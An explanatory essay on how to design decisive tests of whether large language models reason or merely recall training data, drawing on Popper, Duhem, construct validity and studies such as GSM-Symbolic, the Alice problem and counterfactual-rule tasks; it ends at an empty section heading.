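# Decisive tests for claims that AI systems reason or understand, and the limits of falsification

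## What the dispute is about and what makes a test decisive

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT. They answer exam questions, write software and solve mathematical problems. Researchers disagree about whether this shows that the models reason and understand. Some think it does, at least in some domains. Others think that the models reproduce patterns from their training text, and that they appear to think because there is so much of it. The difference matters in practice for problems nobody has tried yet, where a system that works out its answers should still succeed but one that repeats old answers should fail somewhere, perhaps without warning.

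The dispute can arise over a school arithmetic problem. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold in all. A model writes that half of 48 is 24, adds 24 to 48 and answers 72, which is correct. A believer thinks the model worked this out by finding the May figure, which the question leaves unstated, and then adding. A sceptic thinks the model was trained on thousands of problems with the same structure and only put in the new numbers, or was trained on this very problem and repeated the solution. The sceptic's explanation is plausible because the problem comes from the published training portion of GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, prints it in full with its solution. Published text like this easily ends up in a model's training data.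 But a child who does the sum also writes 72, so the correct answer is consistent with both explanations.

### Models, benchmarks and answer keys

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text so far and predicting again. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) note in their survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, that some researchers blame this training objective for the models' mistakes, because it favours statistical pattern completion over deliberate reasoning. But the objective alone doesn't settle the Natalia question, because a model could get good at predicting the last number of a worked sum either by doing the sum or by having stored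 the answer.

A reasoning model is a language model with extra training, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are usually called a chain of thought, but "reasoning trace" is more neutral because it leaves open whether any reasoning lies behind them. The steps could matter because the model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how much step-by-step work it can do for that token. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that writing down intermediate results and reading them back in lets the model get past this limit. In an idealised setting, a model that may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can carry out any computation that takes a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) t(n) steps. This result describes what the design permits and doesn't establish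 whether a particular trained model uses the steps in this way.

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions used to compare models. Each question is called an item, the reference answers form the answer key, and the score is usually the share of items on which the model's response matches the key. MMLU, a popular benchmark of general knowledge, has some 16,000 multiple-choice items on 57 topics. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a smaller benchmark of about 8,500 items on which even the largest models did poorly that year. To produce the items and their answer key, contractors wrote problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem was included if the two answers agreed. This catches most arithmetic errors, but two people can still misread a badly worded question in the same way.

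Scores have since risen a lot, but the dispute continues. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the journalist John Pavlus describes something like whiplash: a team at Apple reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on puzzles, then such models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open research problem in one attempt. He still considers the science far from settled. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, the guest in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), holds that AI does not think or reason as humans do. Song and colleagues call the matter controversial.

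### What instances can prove and refute

Successes do not end the argument, partly because of a point of logic that the philosopher Karl Popper put at the centre of his account of science. No number of instances can prove a general statement, but a single genuine counter-instance refutes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that "All As are X" is equivalent to "No A is not-X", so one A that is not X makes both false, as one black swan does for "all swans are white".

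Both parties to the Natalia dispute make general claims. If the believer says that the model can solve every problem of this type, a thousand correct answers do not prove the claim, but one genuine failure refutes it. If the sceptic says that every correct answer the model gives comes from stored examples, one correct answer that could not have come from storage refutes that claim. Popper thought that passing a test counts for a theory only when the prediction was risky. His model case was Einstein's prediction that light bends towards massive bodies, which was very improbable on the Newtonian physics of the time and which Arthur Eddington's observations supported in 1919. Predicting that a model will get the Natalia problem right is not comparably risky.

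Much depends on whether a conflicting observation is genuine. Popper accepted that in practice one such observation is never enough to reject a theory, because the observer may have measured badly or seen what he hoped to see. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already argued that the problem goes deeper than careless observers.

### What a failed prediction leaves open

Duhem's argument is that a hypothesis taken alone implies nothing anyone could observe. A physicist derives a prediction from the hypothesis together with a whole group of other assumptions, about the instruments, the surroundings and the rest of physics. Write H for the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions and E for the predicted result:

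If H and A₁ and … and Aₙ, then E.
Not E.
Therefore at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

Logic gives no more than that. The experiment shows that there is an error somewhere in the group and leaves its location open.

Suppose a marking program records the model's answer to another word problem as wrong. The believer had predicted a correct mark, but that prediction depended on more than the model's ability to do arithmetic. It also assumed that the answer key was right, that the wording permitted only one answer, that the model had enough room to write out its steps, and that the marking program found the final number in the text. Any of these assumptions could be false instead of the believer's claim, so the wrong mark alone doesn't refute the claim.

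Blaming a failed prediction on a background assumption can be an excuse, but it can also be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts two cases from astronomy. When Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers then tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, by postulating a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and the anomaly remained unexplained until Einstein's general relativity. The two explanations looked equally reasonable beforehand, but astronomers could test each by looking for the planet. Similarly, someone who believes that an AI system reasons or understands, and blames a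 failed test on the answer key, should check the key.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine held a stronger thesis than Duhem's, that people can keep any statement if they make drastic enough changes elsewhere in their beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, Duhem claimed only that a failed test leaves it unclear which assumption is to blame, and he confined this claim to physics, although most later philosophers have thought it holds for testing in every field. Duhem's weaker claim already makes tests of AI systems hard to interpret. It is also more useful than Quine's, because a tester can list many of the auxiliary assumptions and check them one at a time.

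Duhem also concluded that there are no crucial experiments, meaning single experiments that refute one theory and establish its competitor. In the nineteenth century, Foucault tested the theory that light is a stream of particles against the theory that it is a wave. The particle theory implied that light moves faster in water than in air, but Foucault found that it moves more slowly. Duhem argued that this refuted the whole system that Newton and his successors had built around the particles, and that a physicist who wanted to could have built another system around them to fit the result. If he is right, even a decisive test of a claim about AI cannot amount to a proof.

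### The likelihood ratio

A weaker sense is available, and it uses probability. A decisive test is one whose result is probable under one explanation and improbable under its rivals. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(result | claim) / P(result | rival)

The top line is the probability of getting this result if the claim is true, and the bottom line is the probability of getting it if the rival explanation is true. Multiplying the earlier odds on the claim against the rival by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio far above 1 favours the claim, and a ratio close to 0 favours the rival.

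When both sides expect the model to pass, both probabilities are close to 1. Their ratio is then also close to 1, so multiplying the odds by it barely changes them. On the Natalia item, the believer and the sceptic both expect 72, so that answer gives neither a reason to change their mind. Adding ten thousand similar items does not help if both sides expect a pass on every one. A more useful item is one on which working out the answer and recalling a similar problem lead to different answers.

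Duhem's problem also affects the ratio. Suppose the answer key is wrong with probability q and, for simplicity, that a wrong key makes any model fail the item. The probability of a recorded failure is then q + (1 − q) × P(failure | claim, sound key) in the numerator and q + (1 − q) × P(failure | rival, sound key) in the denominator. As q grows, the ratio moves towards 1, however well the item would have separated the two explanations with a sound key. Checking auxiliary assumptions, such as the key's correctness, can therefore make a test more decisive.

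The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has a closely related idea, the severe test. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) says that a claim passes a severe test when it agrees with the data and would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. The Natalia item meets only the first condition. Mayo nonetheless criticizes relying on the ratio alone, because the ratio compares a claim only with whatever rival somebody thought to name. For example, one white swan is overwhelming evidence for "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it hardly tests the 90% figure.

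Her warning applies here because "recall" covers more than one thing. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish memorization, the near-exact reproduction of text the model has seen, from what they confusingly call comprehension, which means learned associations that survive some rewording. They define reasoning as a search through intermediate steps in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far. A model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K may have to reason about the fourth, but after ten thousand it may need only something like muscle memory. So if a tester changes Natalia's name and the number of clips and the model still succeeds, the result counts against memorization but doesn't rule out muscle memory.

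### Four difficulties

Four difficulties make the definition of a decisive test hard to apply. One is that the claims are vague. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya reports that AI researchers have no agreed definition of machine intelligence or of the abilities that people ascribe to language models. If "the model understands arithmetic" has no fixed meaning, nobody can say how probable a given result would be if the claim were true, so the numerator of the ratio is undefined.

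Answer keys are also faulty more often than an outsider would guess. Nwadike and colleagues cite audits of well-known benchmarks in which correcting ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers changed the models' scores and sometimes their rankings.

The hidden workings of AI systems mostly make the denominator of the ratio uncertain, because a tester can't say how probable a correct answer would be under recall without knowing what there was to recall. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, observes that developers keep much of their training data private and that the public has no tool for searching it. A supposedly new result might already be there in other words or another language. Developers also keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Mossel concludes that current claims of reasoning and discovery by these models fail Popper's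 standard altogether. That seems too strong as a general verdict, since a tester who is unsure of the denominator can sometimes still set an upper limit on it, but few outsiders can remove the uncertainty. Looking inside the system is also hard. Song and colleagues describe language models as still largely black boxes, which is why researchers usually judge their reasoning by what they write.

The last difficulty is the number of possible inputs, and it would remain even with a clear claim, a perfect answer key and published training data. There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, so there are 8.1 billion ways to multiply one by another. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues, whose work Ananya describes, looked into training an early OpenAI model on all of them and estimated that it would cost over $12 million. Multiplication is the easy case because the problems can be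 counted, whereas nobody can list all the questions that people might ask a language model in English. Edsger Dijkstra raised the same objection to testing ordinary computer programs decades earlier.

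## Stating a claim so that a result can count against it

Vagueness is the problem a tester can do most to fix before running a test. "The model can add fractions" might mean that it has added fractions correctly at least once, that it usually does, that it always does, or that it adds them the way a competent pupil would. These claims differ in logical form, so the same result can prove one and refute another.

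| Claim | What establishes it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | One sound success | No finite number of failures |
| The model does X reliably | A high success rate on a representative sample | A failure rate clearly above the one claimed |
| The model always does X | Success on every possible case | One sound counterexample |
| The model does X by process P | Evidence about the process, beyond the answers | Evidence that a different process is at work |

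A success is sound if the item, the answer key and the marking have no faults and luck is an unlikely explanation, so a single right answer to a two-option question doesn't count. Failures can't refute an unqualified claim that a model "can" do a task, because the next attempt might succeed. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, mention a team that gave models the same tasks repeatedly and found that the best scores came from answers the models were unlikely to produce, which means the models could do the tasks but would probably fail on any given attempt. A "can" claim is refutable only if it includes limits, such as ten attempts at a fixed wording.

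Claims about process are harder to test because, as with the Natalia problem, calculation and recall can produce the same answer. Even the steps written before a correct answer may not account for it. In the multiplication study that Ananya describes, Dziri's team found correct final answers that followed completely wrong intermediate steps. Answers can still count against a process if it would produce particular mistakes and those mistakes don't appear, but answers alone can't show that the process was used.

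Many disputes continue because the two sides make claims of different forms. If a believer posts a proof that a model got right and a sceptic posts a sum that it got wrong, both may be right, because the proof supports a claim about what the model can do and the sum refutes a claim about what it always does. Sometimes one person switches forms during the dispute. A believer who has shown one impressive success starts to claim reliability, or a sceptic who denied that a model could solve a problem sees it solved and objects that it didn't really reason. The solution refutes the sceptic's original claim, though the new one, which is about process, may be true.

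### What "reasoning" could mean

A process claim needs a definition of the process. Nwadike and colleagues, who treat reasoning as a search, write it formally as a series of states that starts from an input x:

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

The solver chooses each operation f based on the state it has just reached, and it stops at the first state that passes the test H(x, sₖ) = 1, which means it has found what it was looking for. On this definition, converting Fahrenheit to Celsius involves no reasoning, because although it takes two steps, they are the same two whatever the temperature.

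Reducing 91/143 to its lowest terms comes closer. Euclid's method divides 143 by 91, which leaves 52, then 91 by 52, which leaves 39, then 52 by 39, which leaves 13, and finally 39 by 13, which leaves no remainder. So 13 is the largest common divisor and the answer is 7/11. Each remainder determines the next division. The number of divisions varies (50/100 needs only one), and the solver learns when to stop only by reaching a remainder of zero.

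Memorization and what Nwadike and colleagues call comprehension need no such search. One MMLU question is about the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and a model that has memorized the definition can retrieve "appeal to ignorance". In a question from another benchmark, Sammy wants to be where the people are, and one of the options for where he might go is "populated areas". Comprehension is enough to answer this question because "people" and "populated" are strongly associated.

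This definition looks too broad, since a ten-line program for Euclid's method arguably satisfies it and hardly anyone would say that the program reasons. It also looks too narrow, since someone who hears that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, and concludes at once that Socrates is mortal, has made the textbook deduction without searching for anything. Some critics hold that genuine reasoning requires a world model, an internal picture of how things work that lets a system simulate events. Nwadike and colleagues reply that this confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs, and that mathematics and logic need explicit rules rather than experience of the physical world. I find that convincing for mathematics, but much less so for everyday questions about what will fall over.

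The definition also treats reasoning as a process, so a benchmark score can't settle whether a model reasons. Nwadike and colleagues accept this and want testers to examine the model's written steps, but the value of those steps as evidence is disputed. The alternative is to define reasoning by what a reasoner can do, roughly as psychologists do.

### Construct validity

Psychologists can't observe reasoning directly in people either. They call such an ability a construct, and they call the link between a test and the construct the test's construct validity. Bean and colleagues define a benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which its score provides evidence for claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. A model might do well on GSM8K, for example, without having the multi-step mathematical reasoning that the benchmark is meant to measure. For this reason, Melanie Mitchell,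 whom Ananya quotes, warns that beating humans on a benchmark named after an ability doesn't mean beating them at the ability.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the three main accounts of what the link consists of, as they apply to language models. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, asked instead whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score and the uses they make of it. Denny Borsboom's account is the most demanding, because it requires that the ability exist in the test taker and that differences in it cause the differences in scores.

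Freiesleben favours Cronbach and Meehl's approach. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave in ways that resemble it. He adds that research on model internals has mainly found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition. Messick and Kane avoid this problem but offer little help in specifying what the test is supposed to measure, and Kane himself accepted that theoretical constructs typically need a network underneath them.

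Freiesleben would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human cognitive abilities. It puts narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence or completing a syllogism at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. A model's reasoning score is a weighted average of its scores on the reasoning tasks. Testers run many models to check two of the theory's predictions, that models which score well on reasoning also score well on working memory, and that reasoning is unrelated to emotional intelligence. The second prediction seems riskier to me, because newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, which makes positive correlations easy to find.

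The drawback is that Duhem's problem returns. Some studies suggest that language models do very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory. Either a benchmark is faulty or the network is wrong for these systems, and we can't tell which from the scores. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is immature. But changing the network changes what "reasoning" means, so a defender of the claim can answer a bad result by blaming the benchmark or by revising the network, unless the tester has ruled out one of these responses beforehand. The network is also a theory of human minds. Freiesleben defends starting from it because people who read that a model "reasons" will take the word in its human sense.

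I think he is right about claims of broad ability, which can fail if the expected correlations don't appear. Correlations help less with claims about process. The claim that a model gets its answers by adaptive search is a claim about cause, so Borsboom's complaint that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size" applies. Freiesleben answers that if the causal structure exists, it should produce systematic correlations, so their absence would still be informative.

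Most published benchmarks fall short of all three accounts. Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Just 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets.

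These figures involve some judgement. In a sample of 46 papers that were each coded by two reviewers, agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, the gap on statistics is too wide for disagreement between reviewers to explain. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics and have doubts only when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

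### A worked example: fractions

Suppose somebody claims that a model understands fractions. No result counts against this claim as stated, because its defender can call every error a slip. But whatever understanding is, anyone who makes the claim should accept a narrower, testable consequence, that the model adds fractions reliably. Comparing fractions or placing them on a number line would need separate tests.

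Testing whether a system does something "reliably" requires a defined population of items. For adding fractions, a tester could draw 200 sums at random from all sums of two proper fractions with denominators from 2 to 99. There are about 23.5 million of these, and both denominators exceed 12 in about 97% of them. Schoolbook sums would be easier to collect, but they favour small denominators. Bean and colleagues likewise point out that the setters of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, choose numbers that are easy to work with, so success there doesn't predict success with larger numbers.

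The threshold is 95% correct, with one attempt per sum, no calculator, and credit for any equivalent form of the right answer.

The rival explanation is that the model has stored the common school sums and otherwise adds the numerators and denominators separately, so that 1/2 + 1/3 becomes 2/5. That shortcut always gives the wrong answer for positive fractions. If this explanation is right, the model should fail nearly every item in this test but score well on a schoolbook test.

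Before the test, both sides agree that 18 or more failures on the 200 sums will count against the claim. A model that is right 95% of the time fails on 10 sums on average and has only about a 1.2% chance of failing on 18 or more. Having 17 or fewer failures would be almost impossible under the rival hypothesis, so that result would count heavily against the sceptic. A model that is right 90% of the time would still pass more than a quarter of the time, so distinguishing it from a 95% model takes a larger sample.

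A pass also wouldn't rule out that the model had only learned a recipe (multiply the two denominators together and each numerator by the other denominator) without grasping why it works. Under Nwadike and colleagues' definition, following this recipe isn't even reasoning, because the steps never change. A defender who still claims that the model understands would have to name another result that the recipe can't produce.

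### Moving the goalposts

Deciding in advance which result would count against a claim is also the best protection against the common accusation that sceptics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer argues that people in 1995 would mostly have called today's systems humanlike. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that general intelligence has already arrived "by reasonable standards", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. The accusation is fair if a sceptic predicts failure at each new test and never changes their mind when the prediction is wrong.

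The sceptic replies that passing a test can show that the test was a poor proxy, one that a system can master without the ability it stands for. The Winograd Schema Challenge is the best historical case. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. His items come from pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence ending in "small". The machine has to say what "it" refers to, and the answer changes with the word. Each test uses one sentence from a pair, chosen at random, so a crude rule such as picking the most recent noun is right only half the time.

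Levesque stated in advance what a pass would mean. Isaak and Michael report his view that anything that correctly answered a series of Winograd schema questions was probably thinking in the full sense people usually reserve for themselves. At the only competition, in 2016, the best system scored 58%. By November 2019 a system had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences, close to human performance. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) then concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that success did not show commonsense reasoning after all. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped to develop the challenge, so they were changing their own standard after seeing the results.

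I think they were justified, for two reasons. First, other people had predicted this outcome before any machine came close. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques and leave the problem of understanding untouched. Second, there was separate evidence that a model could get some answers right without understanding the sentences. According to Ananya, Yanai Elazar and colleagues altered the sentences until they made no sense, so that a person could only guess, and a language model called RoBERTa still got at least 60% right. It must have been using word associations for some answers, such as "repaired" going with a roof more often than with a tree. But guessing yields 50%, and RoBERTa had scored above 80% on the real sentences in some cases, so 60% doesn't show that associations explain its whole score. Kocijan and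 colleagues also formed their low opinion of language models' common sense in 2022, so we can't assume it applies to current systems.

Their more durable lesson is about how to state the claim. People seem to use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, and the designers assumed that a machine must do so too, so they inferred common sense from success at the task.

A sceptic may fairly reject a test after a machine has passed it if there is evidence, apart from the pass itself, that a system without the ability could also have passed. The bare possibility is not enough, because someone can raise it about any test. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives such evidence about ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that François Chollet designed to resist memorization. It reports that some competitors generated artificial training data for the puzzles, and some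 submitted hundreds of programs to probe the test set. The sceptic should also say which result would now change their mind. Believers should do the same, since they can lower the standard for passing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a loose definition of general intelligence lets existing systems pass trivially, that a strict one may test little more than skill at one type of puzzle, and that in both cases someone with a stake in the verdict chose the definition.

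In 2013, Charles Ortiz and others proposed repairing the Winograd test by making machines explain their answers. The designers left explanations out because they had no clear way to mark them. Kocijan and colleagues suspect that if the test had required explanations, they would now be writing about how hard it is to mark them.

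## Building questions that separate reasoning from recall

Because explanations are hard to mark, most testers still mark answers but change the questions. They look for questions that a model working out its answers would answer differently from a model recalling them. Many are variants of existing questions, altered in a way that should affect a competent solver predictably or not at all.

People are bad at picking such items because they tend to test an idea where it is bound to succeed. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this in 1960 with a game. The player learns that the triple 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule, proposes more triples, hears whether each one fits, and announces the rule once confident. Players typically guess "even numbers increasing by two" and test it with a triple like 8, 10, 12, which fits. But the hidden rule is any three increasing numbers. Every triple that fits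 the guess also fits the rule, so a player who tries only such triples never finds out that the guess is too narrow. Trying 1, 2, 3 would reveal this, because it fits the rule but not the guess.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha worked out in 1987 when each kind of test helps. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets out the cases. If a guess is narrower than the truth, only examples outside the guess can refute it, but if it is broader, examples inside it can. A sceptic who thinks a model succeeds only on familiar problems has made a narrow guess, and giving the model more familiar problems is like trying 8, 10, 12. A believer who thinks a model can add in any notation has made a broad guess. Sums could refute it, but ordinary sums won't, because a model can also answer those by recall. Both the sceptic and the believer need unfamiliar problems that a reasoner could still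 solve.

### New numbers and names

The easiest way to make an item unfamiliar is to turn it into a template. In the Natalia problem, the tester replaces the name with a blank and the 48 with an even number x, so the answer becomes x + x/2. If x is 62, the answer is 93. A model that worked out 72 on the original should also get 93, and a model that had only stored "72" should fail.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, did this with 100 items from the GSM8K test set. They generated 50 versions of each item, making 50 sets of 100, and tested 25 models on them with eight worked examples in the prompt. They also made versions with extra clauses and others with an irrelevant clause. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a small Google model (Gemma2-9b-it) and three OpenAI models, two of which are early reasoning models.

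| Model | Original items | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original items was above the centre of the scores on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some originals had leaked into the training data. They also treat the spread in scores across the 50 sets as a sign of fragile reasoning, since only names and numbers differ between sets.

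The evidence for both conclusions is weaker than it looks. If a model is right 79% of the time, chance alone gives its scores on sets of 100 items a standard deviation of about 4 points (√(0.79 × 0.21/100)). The Gemma model's scores had a standard deviation of only 3 points, so its error rate of about a fifth is enough to explain the spread. The 21 models also don't provide independent evidence of leakage, because they all took the same 100 original problems, and slightly easier numbers there would have helped every model. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the original ranges to prevent this, but they concede in an appendix that their results are not significant under the statistical assumptions of their critics, Ivanova and colleagues.

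Even a clear result would do little to settle whether a model reasons, because a model that has only memorized the recipe "halve it and add" can pass every version of the Natalia problem.

The solution method is less obvious in harder problems. Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 items in MATH, a benchmark well above school arithmetic, as small programs that generate new questions and their answers. One original item asks for the probability that the two Es are apart after someone shuffles the letters of SIXTEEN, which is 5/7. The program generates a string of n letters with two Es, and the answer becomes (n − 2)/n. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, solved the original and one of three new versions. But the generated strings can be 16 letters long, and language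 models read tokens instead of letters, so GPT-4 may simply have miscounted.

Srivastava and colleagues summarise the results as a reasoning gap:

reasoning gap = (accuracy on originals − functional accuracy) / accuracy on originals

Functional accuracy is the share of items on which the model solves the original and all three new versions. According to The Decoder's *Researchers identify a "reasoning gap" in large AI models*, GPT-4 solved all four versions of 541 of the 5,000 items. Srivastava and colleagues interpret a gap of 100% as full memorization and a gap of 0% as true reasoning. The gaps ranged from 58.35% to 80.31%.

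A simple calculation contradicts that reading. A model that recalls nothing and gets any version of any item right 75% of the time would score 75% on the originals but only 0.75⁴, or about 32%, on the strict measure, so its gap would be about 58%. Real models are more consistent, because some items are easy for them in every version, so unreliability probably explains only part of the measured gaps. The models also answered without step-by-step prompting, and Srivastava and colleagues expect better prompting to shrink the gaps.

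### One easy problem, many times

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a handful of very easy problems instead of hundreds of items, and ran each version at least 30 times. In their main problem, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. Changing N and M, which never exceed 7, doesn't make the problem harder, so a model that has grasped the family's structure should do equally well on every version.

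GPT-4 was right about half the time on average, but it was almost always wrong on one pair of numbers and almost always right on another. Chance can't explain this difference, because if GPT-4 had a 50% success rate on every version, the probability of 30 correct answers in 30 attempts would be about one in a billion. Song and colleagues call this kind of instability a robustness failure, to distinguish it from inability.

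The design also includes control problems, its main advantage over the other template studies. One keeps the same family and asks how many girls there are in total. The answer is again M + 1, and a solver has to notice that Alice is a girl and add her to her sisters. Models that collapsed on the main problem did well on this one, so neither the arithmetic nor the parsing of the sentence caused the collapse. The models apparently failed to take the brother's point of view.

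Reasoning models do better, though some remain unstable. DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, scored 97.3% on a selection of MATH problems but averaged 58.8% on a version of the problem about friends instead of siblings. A smaller model trained on R1's output scored 94.3% on the same MATH selection and 0.3% on the friends problem. OpenAI's o3-mini, also from early 2025, stayed above 70% on average across the friends problem and two harder versions, with only weak fluctuations, but Nezhurina and colleagues can't rule out contamination for o3-mini.

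The paper that introduced the Alice problem acknowledges that its problems lack variety. Selection may also be a concern, since testers who try many puzzles and keep the ones that defeat models will always have striking examples. The Alice problem refutes the claim that these models always solve elementary problems, but it doesn't show how often they fail on such problems in general.

### Irrelevant information

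In another kind of variant, the tester adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one item from the irrelevant-clause version of GSM-Symbolic, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. A model that understands the story should ignore their size, while one that matches the text to familiar exercises should subtract the five, because numbers in school problems are nearly always meant to be used. Both o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B answered 185.

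This is the clearest result in the table. GPT-4o's accuracy did not drop when the names and numbers changed, but it fell to 63.1% when the irrelevant clause was added. Mirzadeh and colleagues then put eight worked versions of the same question, without the added clause, into the prompt. The examples should have shown the models exactly which steps were needed, but the Llama model they examined did not improve by more than the margin of error.

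The method misleads when a sensible reader would also use the added clause. Another item asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. At $9 a loaf and $3 a muffin, the difference is $60. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items and answered $39. Mirzadeh and colleagues count this as a failure, but the word "if" invites that reading, and people generally assume that a speaker mentions things for a reason. The kiwi item gives readers no similar reason to subtract. We can't tell how much of the 32-point fall is a failure of reasoning without knowing how many items resemble the one about loaves.

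### Altered rules

A tester can also keep the problem and change the rules. The last step of Natalia's problem is 48 + 24. Base 9 has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten, so 8 + 4 makes one nine with three left over. The solver writes 3, carries 1 and gets 73. A model that applies the stated rule answers 73, while one that repeats familiar base-10 addition answers 72, so that particular wrong answer is evidence of recall.

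In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 tasks that change the rules of familiar ones, including chess with the knights and bishops swapped and a programming language that counts from one instead of zero. On two-digit addition with step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. When judging whether chess opening moves were legal, it was 87.8% accurate with the normal starting position and 53.6% accurate with the altered one, hardly better than guessing.

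Wu and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 had understood the new rule by giving it a much simpler task that depends on the same rule, such as naming the next number in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of those right. Sums tend to have more digits in base 9 than in base 10, and more still in base 8, yet GPT-4 did much better in base 8 (60.2%) than in base 9. This pattern is hard to explain by difficulty, but it fits recall, because base 8 is more common than base 9, as Wu and colleagues point out, and presumably more common in the training data as well.

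GPT-4's base-9 score rose to 88.4% when the prompt contained 16 worked examples. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so GPT-4 must already have had most of what it needed to add in base 9. The low score without examples refutes the claim that it did so reliably when simply told to, but not the claim that it could. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, which fits these figures better than the view that GPT-4 only reasons or only recites.

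Passing a test with altered rules wouldn't prove reasoning, because the altered rules may be in the training data. For example, textbooks teach base 9, and people play a chess variant that rearranges the pieces.

These figures describe GPT-4 in 2023 and may not hold for its successors. A related test of 2026 models uses open-ended questions about what would follow if some fact about the world were different. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were all far from perfect on it and did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. But a low score can also mean that an answer left out consequences the grader wanted, so it is weaker evidence of recall than an answer of 72 when the correct answer is 73.

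### Difficulty raised in steps

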